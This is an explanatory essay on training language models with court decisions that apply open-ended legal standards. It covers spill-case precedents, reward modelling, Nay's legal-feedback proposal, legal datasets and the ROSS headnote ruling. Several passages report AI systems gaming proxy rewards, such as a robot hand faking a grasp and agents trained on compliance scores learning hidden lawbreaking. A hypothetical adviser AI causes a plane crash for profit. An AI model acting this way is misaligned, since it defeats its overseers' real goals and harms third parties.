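# Training AI systems on how courts apply open-ended legal standards

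## Rules, standards and how courts apply them

Much of the law governs conduct through open-ended terms. A shopkeeper must take reasonable care to keep customers safe, a party to a contract must perform it in good faith, and a trustee must be loyal to the people whose money the trustee manages. Nobody has drawn up a complete list of the acts these terms require. Judges and juries decide what a term required of a particular person after something has gone wrong, and in many cases a judge then publishes an account of what happened, which side won and why.

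Some researchers propose training AI systems on these published decisions. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, starts from the problem that nobody can write down in advance how an AI system should act in every situation. People who draft contracts and statutes have the same problem, and they deal with it partly by using open-ended terms. People can develop a shared understanding of such a term and apply it to situations that no drafter foresaw.

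### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call an open-ended directive a standard and contrast it with a rule, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco's *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* gives as examples of rules a 45 mph speed limit and the requirement that a US president be at least 35. An officer can apply the first with a radar gun, and anyone can apply the second with the candidate's birth certificate. A standard gets its content only when somebody applies it to particular facts, which takes judgement about the standard's purpose. A driver doing 40 in thick fog obeys the speed limit but may still breach the standard of reasonable care.

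*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known comparison of the two, is an economic analysis of when a legal command gets its content and who bears the cost of working that content out. Lawmakers who write a rule have to decide beforehand what conduct they want, so rules typically cost more to create. A standard costs less to write, but everyone who wants to comply has to work out what it requires, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and a court has to do the same when it judges what somebody did. The cost of drafting falls once and the other costs recur, so the better choice depends largely on how often the situation comes up. Speed limits suit a rule because millions of people drive every day, and it would be wasteful for each of them to research the right speed.

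Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a rule than with a standard that gets its content only after they have acted, because they can more easily find out what the rule requires. He distinguished when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be crude or very intricate, and so can a court's application of a standard.

Three standards come up repeatedly in the debate about AI training:

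- Reasonable care is the care that an ordinary, reasonable person would take in the circumstances, which is neither the most care possible nor the least (scholars dispute whether "reasonable" describes what people usually do or what they ought to do). A person who takes less care than that and causes harm is negligent and generally has to compensate the victim.
- Good faith, in contract law, means dealing honestly with the other party and not using the letter of the contract to defeat what that party could justifiably expect from it.
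- A fiduciary duty falls on someone who manages another's affairs, such as a trustee, a company director or a lawyer. It requires that person to act with care and to put the other's interests ahead of their own.

### A spill on a shop floor

Suppose a shopper slips on a spill in a grocery store, is hurt, and sues. The store owes its customers reasonable care, but it does not guarantee a dry floor. Unless an employee caused the spill or knew about it, the case usually depends on constructive notice, meaning whether the spill had been there long enough that staff taking ordinary care should have found it.

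Illinois law doesn't set a specific number of minutes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, a federal court that hears appeals from Illinois and two neighbouring states, has applied that law to spills several times, and two of its cases involve almost the same length of time.

Willard Peterson slipped in a Wal-Mart aisle on shaving lotion from a broken can and severely injured his knee. By his own account, he had stood there for ten minutes, waiting for his wife, without seeing an employee or hearing anything break. The trial judge thought ten minutes too short for the store to have had notice and ended the case before trial. Posner (2001), in *Peterson v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, reversed that ruling because Illinois had no fixed rule that ten minutes is always too short. He reasoned that a big self-service store with smooth floors and heavy traffic has more people to knock things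 off shelves and more people to slip on them. Continuous patrols would cost more than they were worth, but frequent ones might be necessary, and they need not cost much because employees walk the aisles anyway. Wal-Mart had also hurt its own case by presenting evidence that its staff patrolled constantly, since staff who did so may have been careless to miss the lotion.

In December 2003 Lenora Reid slipped on a pink milkshake in a Kohl's department store. A manager had walked past the spot at most ten minutes earlier and seen nothing. Reid argued that the milkshake had partly melted and so must have been there for some time, but nobody knew how thick it had been originally, and the court dismissed her inference as speculation. Bauer (2008), in *Reid v. Kohl's Department Stores, Inc*, ruled for the store. He concluded that no reasonable person could find that staff should have discovered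 the spill within ten minutes, because the store was almost empty that afternoon, which made a spill less likely, and the manager had followed a sensible inspection routine.

A ten-minute rule would have saved both stores the argument, but it would also have treated a crowded Wal-Mart and a nearly empty Kohl's alike. A common reason for choosing a standard is to avoid treating such different situations alike.

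Illinois is not unusual in this. The Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied a Texas test under which the hazard must have existed long enough to give the owner a reasonable opportunity to discover it. Legislatures sometimes choose the same approach. Florida's 2010 statute on spills uses the phrase "such a length of time" instead of a figure, as the law firm Marshall Dennehey explains in *Slip and Fall Summary Judgment Equation*.

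### What an opinion contains

A court states the facts, the result and its reasons in a document called an opinion. *Cruz v. Costco Wholesale Corporation* (Hamilton, 2025), a recent Seventh Circuit opinion also about a spill, has all the usual parts and begins with the facts. Reyna Cruz fell in a Costco food court and eventually had back surgery. A manager's report mentioned about five drops of fruit smoothie on the floor. Surveillance video of the 28 minutes before the fall showed neither a spill nor anyone cleaning one up.

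The history of the lawsuit comes next. The trial judge had granted summary judgment to Costco, ending the case without a trial because he thought no reasonable jury could find for Cruz. The question on appeal is therefore whether a reasonable jury could find that Costco had breached its duty to keep the floor reasonably safe.

The reasons take up most of the document. Hamilton set out the Illinois law on constructive notice and then went through the evidence. If no spill happened during the 28 minutes on the video, a jury could infer that the smoothie was already on the floor when the recording began, and then find that a store using ordinary care would have discovered it.

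A holding is the court's answer to the legal question it had to decide. In *Cruz* the main holding is that a reasonable jury could find that Costco had notice, and the opinion ends by sending the case back for trial. Hamilton did not decide that Costco had been careless. He pointed out that a jury might conclude there had never been a smoothie on the floor, or that the liquid came from a red item that another customer may have dropped a few minutes before the fall. One opinion can contain a holding for each side, and Hamilton ruled against Cruz on her second argument, that customers found several spills a week in the food court, because she had no evidence that the staff left those spills lying.

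Judges also make remarks that are not needed to answer the question. Lawyers call these dicta, and later courts are not bound to follow them. In practice, dicta can be hard to tell from holdings, and courts get it wrong.

Two railway cases show how. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a driver approached a crossing at five or six miles an hour and did not look, although he had eighteen feet in which he could plainly have seen the train. That was enough to decide the case against him, but the Supreme Court added that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near must stop and get out of the vehicle. Lower courts later relied on *Goodman* to reject the claim of John Pokora, whose truck was hit by a train after parked boxcars had hidden the main track from him.

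When Pokora's case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1934, Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the remark had been unnecessary on the facts of *Goodman* and had caused confusion ever since. He declined to treat it as a general rule. Drivers rarely get out to look, he wrote, and doing so often does no good, because a train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds and may arrive just as the driver gets back to the truck. The Court left a jury to decide whether Pokora had been reasonably cautious, abandoning its earlier attempt to turn that standard into a rule.

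### How precedent fills in a standard

A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow or must take into account. In the United States, a court must follow the holdings of the courts above it in the same system. It may also consult decisions from elsewhere for their reasoning, as Posner did in *Peterson* when he cited cases from Louisiana, Missouri and New York alongside those from Illinois.

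When judges apply a standard, they use precedent largely by comparing the facts of the case before them with those of earlier cases. Hamilton's treatment of the earlier spill cases is typical. In *Reid*, the manager's inspection showed that the milkshake could not have been there for more than ten minutes. In *Zuppardi v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2014), the evidence showed only that a puddle had been there for at least a few minutes and gave no basis for estimating how much longer. Both stores won. Cruz's video supported a finding that the spill had been there for at least 28 minutes, and no inspection showed that it was more recent, so her case could go to a jury.

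Each decision of this sort gives a lawyer who advises a store another case to compare with a new spill, so the lawyer can predict roughly how a court would treat it. The decisions also clarify which circumstances count. Hamilton listed the time on the floor, customer traffic, the probability of a fall, the cost of patrols, and whether the store's inspection procedures were reasonable and its staff carried them out. A store's own paperwork can matter. In a 2011 Illinois case that he cited, the evidence was enough for a trial because a Wendy's manual called for an inspection every fifteen minutes and there was testimony that grease had been on the floor for twenty.

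After decades of such cases there is still no number, and Illinois judges do not appear to want one.

### Judge and jury

In an American negligence trial, the judge decides questions of law, and the jury, a group of laypeople, decides what happened and whether the conduct was reasonable. The judge decides the jury's questions when the evidence could reasonably support only one answer. In *Peterson*, *Reid* and *Cruz*, the courts ruled on whether a jury should have the chance to decide, not on what a jury would have decided.

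Judges usually explain their rulings, at least in the cases that matter to later courts, but juries generally do not. A typical verdict consists of the winner's name and, if that is the plaintiff, a sum of money. In Utah a jury awarded $3,680 to a shopper who had slipped on dry spaghetti in a Safeway. The store appealed, arguing that nobody had shown how long the spaghetti had been on the floor. In *Ohlson v. Safeway Stores, Inc.* (Wilkins, 1977), the state's supreme court upheld the award. In an appeal like this, the court explains why the law permitted the verdict, but readers do not learn which facts persuaded the jurors or how quickly they thought a careful store would have swept up.

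### How developers train a language model

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that generate text. Developers usually train them in several stages.

The first and largest stage is pre-training. Developers take an enormous collection of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of the text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a very large number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Given the first half of a court opinion about a spilled milkshake, it will continue in the same style, but at this point it has no particular tendency to give a shopkeeper good advice.

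Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In the simplest version, each example pairs an input with the output the developers want, called the label. An input might describe a store, a spill and what the staff did about it, and the label might be a court's assessment of the staff's conduct. Fine-tuning adjusts the model in the same way as pre-training. Developers want the model to do well on inputs outside the set, and Nay describes this ability to generalize to new situations as the whole purpose of machine learning. To check for it, developers hold some examples back from training and test the model on them.

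In reinforcement learning there is no model answer to copy. The language model produces an output, receives a score for it, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to do it. In the most common method, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the training procedure assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

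1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A is one point ahead and about 88% if A is two points ahead. The procedure adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model then scores the language model's outputs.

The scores only estimate what the raters would have preferred. A language model trained hard enough on them can drift towards outputs that score well but that no rater would have chosen, so developers commonly penalize it for moving too far from where it started. That penalty does not correct mistakes in the raters' own choices, which affect the scores and therefore the model's behaviour.

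## The proposal to teach standards from court decisions

The people who compare a language model's answers to provide training feedback have biases and inconsistent preferences, and they often fail to foresee the consequences of actions they approve of. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), John Nay proposed drawing the feedback from court opinions instead, an idea he called reinforcement learning with legal feedback. Nay was then a fellow at a Stanford centre for legal informatics, which treats law as information that computers can process, and had co-founded an investment firm.

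He argues that directions to an AI system are always incomplete, and that standards help people deal with the same problem. He adds that courts have published many authoritative decisions on what those standards require, and that a model can learn from these decisions and apply the lessons to situations no court has considered.

### Goals that nobody can write out in full

A developer could try to program the right act for every situation, infer it from many human ratings, or describe it in the model's instructions. Nay thinks all three methods fall short, however powerful the model, because people have limited time and foresight, so whatever they specify leaves something out. Any scoring of a system's acts is a proxy for what people actually want, and training covers only a small fraction of the situations the system will meet later.

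Training on a proxy can produce behaviour that scores well but defeats the purpose of the training. In one experiment, people watched a robot hand through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to have grasped a ball. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. A program learning a video game killed its character at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second.

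Even a speed limit leaves some room for interpretation. Fifty-two programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits, and when researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of citations varied significantly. Nay doesn't expect more capable AI to remove the problem. A more capable system is better at predicting what people mean, but it is also better at scoring well on a proxy for their goal. He cites experiments in which more capable agents scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal.

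### The artificial financial adviser

Nay's main example is an AI system that manages a client's retirement savings on its own. The client first tells it to maximize her expected wealth at retirement, and it adopts an extremely risky strategy. Expected wealth averages good and bad outcomes without accounting for how badly she needs the money in the bad ones. Suppose one portfolio will certainly be worth $800,000, while another has a 10% chance of being worth $10 million and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. The system picks the second because its expected value is $1 million, even though she will probably retire with nothing.

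The developers change the goal to maximizing the probability that the client has a minimum comfortable amount, and they generate much more training data. The account grows steadily for years, but when the client retires, she finds that she cannot sell the assets without driving their price down to almost nothing. Nay thinks this is plausible, since many of the richest people hold most of their wealth in one company and would lower its share price by selling a lot at once. He also imagines a system that bets against certain shares and then causes a plane crash that lowers their price. An instruction about the client's wealth gives the system no reason to avoid this.

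In the third version, the client keeps the second goal and adds "and serve as a fiduciary to me". Nay expects those words to convey much general knowledge about what not to do, more than anyone could list as rules. But he asks the reader to assume that researchers have already confirmed, in a large number of simulations, that the model understands the standard and complies with it. A sceptic would doubt that assumption, so the example illustrates the proposal but is not evidence for it.

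The plane crash is also a harder case than the unsaleable assets, because a fiduciary owes loyalty to the client, who profits from the crash, and not to the victims, who are strangers. Nay claims more broadly that legal language, unlike plain language or computer code, has a built-in aim of limiting the harm people do to others. The system would have to learn much more law than this one standard to provide that protection.

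### From contracts to court opinions

Nay compares the client's instruction to a contract with gaps, as the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield did in 2019. A term such as "reasonable" can fill the gaps better than a rule. A driver who obeys a 60 mph limit may get a dying passenger to hospital too late, whereas an instruction to drive reasonably could allow the driver to go faster in an emergency.

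Nay argues that the instruction should use legal terms, even though ordinary words are flexible too. He compares plain language, computer code and legal language by how consistently people interpret them and how much context they carry. Code is consistent but literal. When someone exploits a bug in a smart contract, an agreement that software enforces automatically, the parties have to turn to other people or the courts to sort it out. Plain language carries context, but people interpret it less consistently. He argues that legal terms do better on the two measures together because courts have applied them so often. By his estimate, a client who writes "act like a fiduciary" invokes hundreds of thousands of recent acts that courts have assessed.

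Each of those acts could become a state-action-reward example, which records a situation (the state), what someone did in it (the action), and how the court assessed the act (the reward). Nay built a test set of such examples from about 500 opinions to see whether models could predict the courts' assessments. He treats success as partial evidence that a model understands the standard, but says there is much more to being a fiduciary.

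### Learning a standard before a court rules

Kaplow argued that rules cost more to create and standards cost more to apply. Nay thinks the reverse is true of standards for AI systems, because training a model on a standard is expensive, but the trained model can then apply it cheaply to situations nobody listed in advance. He adds that the model doesn't need a court to settle what the standard means, because it has learned the meaning from past decisions, and that developers can update it with newer ones.

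To some extent, the claim describes what people already do, since a store manager doesn't ask a judge before mopping a floor. The difference is that every manager has to learn what ordinary care involves, while developers can train a model once and copy it.

The claim is harder to defend when the facts are new. Suppose a supermarket has ceiling cameras and software that detects a spill within seconds. It is early, the store is almost empty, and both employees are serving customers. An AI system has to decide whether to call one of them away or leave the spill for the next patrol. In *Reid* the store won although the milkshake might have been on the floor for ten minutes, so a model trained on such cases might learn that ten minutes is acceptable in a quiet store. It might equally learn that staff must clean up a spill about as soon as sensible precautions would reveal it, which in this store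 means almost at once. Both lessons fit *Peterson*, *Reid* and *Cruz*, but here they lead to opposite decisions.

It is also unclear whether the store already knew about the spill, because the judges in those cases had no reason to consider whether an alert that no employee has read counts as knowledge.

More spill cases from stores without cameras would not settle either point. The model would still produce an answer, and if a thousand stores used it, they would all act on the same guess until a court ruled. Nay accepts part of this, since he writes that any ultimate legal question ends in a court opinion. An AI system, like a manager, can act on a standard without waiting for a court, but in a new kind of case a court may have to settle what the standard requires.

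Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2025 law journal article, compares judging with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act according to human values. A judge looks for a pattern in the precedents and extends it to the new case, much as a language model extends patterns in its training data. If the precedents can be extended in more than one way, the judge chooses by considering justice, policy or principle, and gives reasons that later judges can use. Developers make a similar choice when they fine-tune a model to prefer some likely outputs over others.

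The comparison is limited because precedent sometimes obliges judges to follow decisions they disagree with, as Caputo notes, whereas training an AI system on the same decisions only makes some outputs more probable.

Caputo also argues that rules and cases depend on each other. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a park that bans vehicles, where people need examples to work out what counts as a vehicle. A court opinion, in turn, contains far more facts than the decision depended on, so readers need something like a rule to tell which facts mattered. Labeling *Reid* only as a win for the store doesn't show whether the ten minutes, the empty store or the inspection routine made the difference.

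Caputo therefore wants to teach models which features matter across cases as well as how to resolve particular cases. He suggests that AI tools draft rules for a range of scenarios, with illustrative examples, and that people respond to both. The labels would then come from those people rather than from courts.

### Where legal data could enter training

Nay suggests several ways of using legal data. Developers could add more legal text to pre-training, fine-tune models on legal tasks, or have lawyers give feedback on a model's answers. For AI systems that act as well as write, he lists six further uses for researchers to investigate:

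- as constraints, which limit what the system may do whatever its goal;
- in the reward, so that the legal assessment of an act affects its score during training;
- in the way the system represents its surroundings;
- as a guide to which situations and acts the system explores during training;
- as input to a world model, a learned simulation in which a system can practise;
- in pre-training, or as a starting tendency towards some acts and away from others.

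The choice between the first two matters a great deal. Let R be the score for doing the task and L a legal score, with higher values for acts that a court would probably approve. If developers put the law in the reward, they might train the system to maximize

R + λL,

where λ sets how much the legal score counts. If they use it as a constraint, the system maximizes R only among acts for which L is at least some minimum. Under the first formula, a large enough profit can outweigh a probable breach of duty. Under the second it cannot, although everything then depends on where the developers set the minimum. Nay has suggested using legal data mainly in the reward when the aim is to convey what a user wants, and mainly as constraints when the aim is to protect other people.

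In either case, L would usually come from a model that predicts how courts would rule, so it is itself a proxy. Legal feedback changes who supplies the labels, but a system can still drift towards acts that the predictor scores too highly.

### Who should supply the labels

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay compares court decisions with three other sources of labels: surveys, people who label situations as ethical or unethical, and the beliefs of AI developers. Learning from crowd judgements is technically much like learning from court decisions. He cites *Scruples*, a collection of a community's ethical judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes. He objects that survey answers and crowd judgements lack authority, because when people disagree, no accepted procedure turns their answers into a single decision that binds them all. A court can settle a disagreement about what reasonable care required,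 and without a ruling a developer can ask a lawyer.

Developers mostly train models using documents they write themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own a model specification. In one common method, a second model judges outputs against the written principles, and its judgements are used as training feedback. Caputo notes that Anthropic's engineers wrote the original constitution, although they drew on outside material. He also notes that neither company had fully incorporated the results of its experiments in public consultation.

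In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on law as a source for AI design, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) find that these documents give less detailed guidance than case law. Guidance on a principle such as upholding fairness consists of a few short scenarios, and the original constitution contained conflicting values with little help on how to resolve the conflicts. The newer documents are longer, and Anthropic's 2026 revision tries to deal with such conflicts. The question of who decides what goes into these documents remains.

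Nay favors law largely because he considers it the most legitimate source of societal values available. Developers have little connection with most of the people their systems affect, he argues, and it is unclear how anyone would choose an ethics on those people's behalf. He concedes that law reflects who has held political power and aggregates citizens' preferences imperfectly. Kolt and colleagues add that people who cannot agree on whether an act is moral often have a procedure for deciding whether it is lawful. In their account of how democracies ideally work, the public can vote, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions.

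The argument applies more directly to statutes than to many of these standards. Judges developed much of the law of negligence and good faith case by case, and the public's influence on it is indirect. Legislatures can step in, as Florida's did on spills, but they usually leave the details to the courts.

Nay also sees a practical advantage in court decisions. Judges rule on disputes about medicine or finance without matching the parties' expertise, and he hopes people could assess a system more capable than themselves in the same way. He thinks ethics offers no comparable check, because nobody outside the system has the authority to resolve a disagreement. However, judges can hear rival experts and make the parties hand over documents, and people would need some equivalent to check a system whose decisions they could not follow.

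### Objections and the idea of a lower bound

When Nay presented the argument on an online AI safety forum, one reader replied that it addressed the wrong problem, because a very capable system would understand the law and what people want without special training but might not care. Nay answered that a system would not automatically gain this understanding. Many standards and working methods exist mainly in the heads of legal experts, so people would have to put them into a usable form and then verify what a system had learned.

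That answer does not solve the motivation problem, and Nay does not claim that it does. He thinks that learning the law could be enough to align a system with society if training does not lead the system to deceive people to gain power. If it does, other techniques would have to remove that tendency, and the law would then help to specify the system's goals.

Reinforcement learning with legal feedback changes a system's behaviour as well as its knowledge, because it makes actions with good legal scores more probable. But Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who train towards a measure of legal compliance may inadvertently teach systems to break the law in ways that are hard to detect. They add that most existing tests measure how well a system performs legal tasks, not whether it obeys the law while doing other work.

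Readers of the forum also objected that law expresses only some human values. Different countries have different laws, some of them unjust, and it is usually legal to lie or to make a child cry. Nay replied that an AI system could adopt its user's ethical views when it acts for that person alone. When its acts affect many people, somebody has to choose among their ethical views, and he thought this would take something like an elected council that everyone agreed to respect. His reply supports giving law priority where people's interests conflict, but it doesn't show that law covers all human values.

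Kolt and colleagues take a more modest position, calling compliance with law a lower bound that is necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. Court decisions have a smaller role in their proposal than in Nay's. They discuss the content of legal rules, methods of legal interpretation, and legal structures such as fiduciary duty, and they treat data that lawyers might label for training as one resource among several. They distinguish designing systems that follow the law from regulating companies, and they don't want the first to replace the second.

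Even as a lower bound, the law is a problem if it requires too much or the wrong thing. Civil disobedience is sometimes justified, and Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They find it harder to say what it should do about a tax law that mainly harms a minority with little political power. A system that picks which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law.

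Another difficulty is that legislators and judges wrote with people in mind. An act that is harmless when one person does it may cause harm when thousands of AI agents do it very quickly. Lawmakers also expect only partial enforcement, so a self-driving car that never broke a traffic law might disrupt practices that the public accepts, such as speeding in a medical emergency. Standards handle the emergency better than rules do, because a court applying a standard can consider why the driver was speeding. They help less with the speed and scale of AI agents, since few past cases involved anything comparable.

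Nay wants people to keep control of lawmaking, including the writing of judicial opinions, because court decisions are worth learning from only if they express human judgement. Kolt and colleagues share this concern and note that researchers are already studying how AI systems might draft legislation and opinions. If judges relied on language models to write their opinions, developers who trained on those opinions would partly be training on the output of other models.

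## The court opinions available for training

Nay's proposal requires many machine-readable court decisions. Copyright does not cover judicial opinions in the United States, so developers need no permission to copy them. The opinions used to be harder to get, because private publishers printed many of them in bound volumes and later sold access to searchable databases. Several free collections now exist, and they overlap heavily because they draw on the same few sources.

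### The main collections

The Caselaw Access Project supplies most of the older decisions. Between 2013 and 2018, the Harvard Law School Library scanned about 40 million pages of court decisions and converted them to text. The collection has more than 6.7 million cases covering 360 years, according to Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project*. The oldest date from 1658, according to LawNext's *The Inside Story of the Caselaw Access Project* (2024). The lab estimated in *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project* (2024) that its cases represent almost all the precedential law in the country. Ravel Law, a legal start-up, paid for the scanning, as did LexisNexis after buying Ravel in 2017. The agreement with Harvard restricted commercial use until 1 March 2024, so companies can now train on the cases freely.

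Harvard's scans stop in 2018. For newer decisions, developers mostly turn to CourtListener, a website run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, which holds over 10 million opinions from hundreds of jurisdictions. Its programs collect new opinions from courts' websites, and in 2024 it added Harvard's cases. Some decisions since 2018 exist only in books. *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law* (Price, 2026) reported a plan to scan 2.5 million more pages by autumn 2026. Developers can download the case-law database as bulk files. Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* lists faster services for members and companies that sign commercial agreements.

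Other datasets repackage these two. COLD Cases combines them into 8.3 million decisions, with information about each one, in a format meant for machine learning (LLRX, *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?*). In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text for pre-training general models. Its legal part contains Harvard's cases and about 900,000 more from 479 courts on CourtListener. They kept only legal texts in the public domain. They also warned against a common mistake with web data, which is to assume that an open licence on a collection necessarily covers the documents inside it.

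*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) is an older and broader collection of about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal text from 35 sources, including court opinions, contracts, statutes, regulations and law school casebooks. All of it was already public and most of it was under permissive licences, but a company would have to check the terms of some sources.

### Thin coverage

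According to LLRX, CourtListener has a fairly complete set of recent state and federal appellate opinions. *Is CourtListener Reliable?*, a review by the vendor Vaquill AI, notes that its coverage of trial courts varies by jurisdiction. Training data drawn from CourtListener would therefore include many rulings on, for example, whether a jury could find a store careless, but fewer findings by trial judges about what the store's staff did.

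Few opinions are available on some subjects because governments withhold the records. Federal courts keep juvenile criminal records confidential, judges sometimes seal cases, and US agencies keep immigration and Social Security disability applications from public view. Disputes that ended without a written opinion are missing from every collection.

All of these collections are mainly American. The ECHR-CASES dataset builds prediction tasks from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that governments have violated people's rights. It could help a model learn how judges review a government's conduct, but it contains little about private duties, such as what a shopkeeper owes a customer. Other researchers have pre-trained a model on Chinese legal documents. German courts remove all identifying information from the judgments they publish, while Chinese and Canadian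 courts usually name the parties to ordinary civil cases.

### From scanned pages to usable text

Software that converts page images to text makes mistakes. Most are harmless, but misreading "10 minutes" as "19 minutes" in a spill case could teach a model the wrong lesson. Comparing the scan with another copy of the same opinion would catch many such errors.

Those other copies can distort both training and testing. An example reproduced in *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) cites a New York consumer case that has three citations because three series of law books printed it. A developer who merges the main collections will have several copies of many opinions. The opinions that CourtListener collects from websites may lack some page numbers and parallel citations, so a program may have to compare the texts to find the duplicates. If it misses them, some cases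 count more than others in training. Worse, one copy may end up in the training set and another in the test set, and the model can then get the test question right because it has memorized the case.

Developers also have to connect a ruling to its appeal. In *Peterson*, Posner reversed the trial judge, so a dataset that includes both rulings without linking them contains opposite answers on the same facts. Free Law Project's *Bulk Legal Data* explains that one docket (the court's record of a case) in CourtListener's database can contain several groups of opinions. Rulings by the same court in the same case are therefore already together, but an appeal normally has a separate docket in a higher court.

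A later decision in another case can also deprive an opinion of its force. Lawyers check for this with Shepard's and KeyCite, commercial services that flag overruled opinions. CourtListener does not yet have a comparable flag, though Free Law Project is developing one. Finding the sentences that overrule earlier decisions is easy to automate because judges usually say plainly that they are overruling something. A general language model that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 0.958 out of 1 on this task, using 2,400 sentences from the legal research company Casetext. The developer still has to work out which earlier decision a sentence refers to and how much of that decision it affects.

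Opinions also contain a lot of personal information. US federal courts publish nearly everything in a civil case unless a judge seals it, but they remove dates of birth, identity numbers, account numbers and children's names. Henderson and colleagues suggest that developers remove at least these details from any training text, even public text, because models can reproduce what they memorize. Some researchers recommend removing all names, but this would make the opinions harder to use because lawyers and judges refer to cases by the parties' names.

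Off-the-shelf privacy tools can remove too much. Henderson and colleagues tested one that looks for details protected under US health privacy law. They ran it on decisions about veterans' benefits and injured federal workers, and it flagged dates in 99% of them. Deleting dates and times from spill cases would remove the facts that often decide them.

The same team tested four filters that developers use to remove offensive text. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that the descendants of enslaved Africans could not be citizens. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), it struck down a ban on interracial marriage and quoted the ban in its opinion. All four filters rated the quotation in *Loving* as more toxic than a passage from *Dred Scott*, so a developer who removed high-scoring documents could delete *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*. The researchers also took 5,000 sentences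 that one filter had rated toxic and added two sentences on either side, which lowered the scores by 55 to 57 percentage points. In some of the examples they checked, the longer passage was still plainly offensive.

### Copying publishers' headnotes

A cleaned opinion still has no label. Commercial publishers write something close to one, called a headnote, which is a short summary of a point of law placed above the opinion. In a headnote for *Reid*, a publisher might write that a store was not on notice of a spill at most ten minutes old when few customers were around and a manager had just walked past. Paying lawyers to write thousands of headnotes would be expensive.

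The start-up ROSS Intelligence used headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, to build a search engine that answered questions with passages from opinions. It needed examples of good and bad answers, so it hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters turned thousands of headnotes into questions. The passage labelled great was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so in effect ROSS got that label from Westlaw too.

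Thomson Reuters sued, and in February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He compared an editor to a sculptor who chooses what to cut from a block of marble. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes To Train AI Legal Search Competitor* explains that, by this reasoning, even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion can be protected, because the editor chose which words to take.

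The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that fair use did not excuse ROSS's copying. ROSS argued that protecting headnotes would give Thomson Reuters a monopoly over the law. According to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, the court replied that anyone could still use the opinions. ROSS also relied on the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a text if there are very few ways to express its idea, but the court thought there were many ways to express a legal principle.

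To decide whether a use is fair, American courts weigh four factors, and National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* sets out how the court applied them:

- The purpose of the use counted against ROSS, which was building a commercial rival that did much the same job as Westlaw. It could have worked from the free opinions and used headnotes because that was easier.
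- The nature of the work favoured ROSS, since headnotes are published and mostly factual.
- The amount taken counted against it because it had copied whole headnotes.
- The effect on the market also counted against it, partly because publishers can now license headnotes as AI training data.

The nonprofit Authors Alliance, in the full title of its response, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), accuses the judges of getting merger wrong and doing a disservice to fair use. The merger argument is strongest for headnotes that stay close to the opinion. Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language and to describe the law accurately, so they have less freedom than most writers.

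ROSS asked the full court to rehear the case (Schliep, 2026, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court declined on 2 December (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). The trial court still has to deal with the remaining issues and damages.

The decision does not settle whether a developer may train a general language model on headnotes. The court distinguished ROSS's system, which only found existing passages, from AI that generates text. A developer whose model advises shopkeepers would compete less directly with Westlaw, which could change the first factor. But that developer could also use the free opinions instead, and it would be taking material that Thomson Reuters could license. Buying a licence or creating labels from the opinions themselves is safer.

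### Judges' own summaries

Judges summarize earlier decisions too, and copyright does not cover their summaries. When American judges cite a case, they often add a note in parentheses that begins with "holding that" and states what the earlier court decided. Zheng and colleagues used these notes to build CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a passage from an opinion with the note removed, followed by five possible notes, one of which is the original. The wrong answers are the notes from elsewhere whose wording is closest to the original's, up to a similarity cut-off, since near-identical notes would have made the questions impossible to answer.

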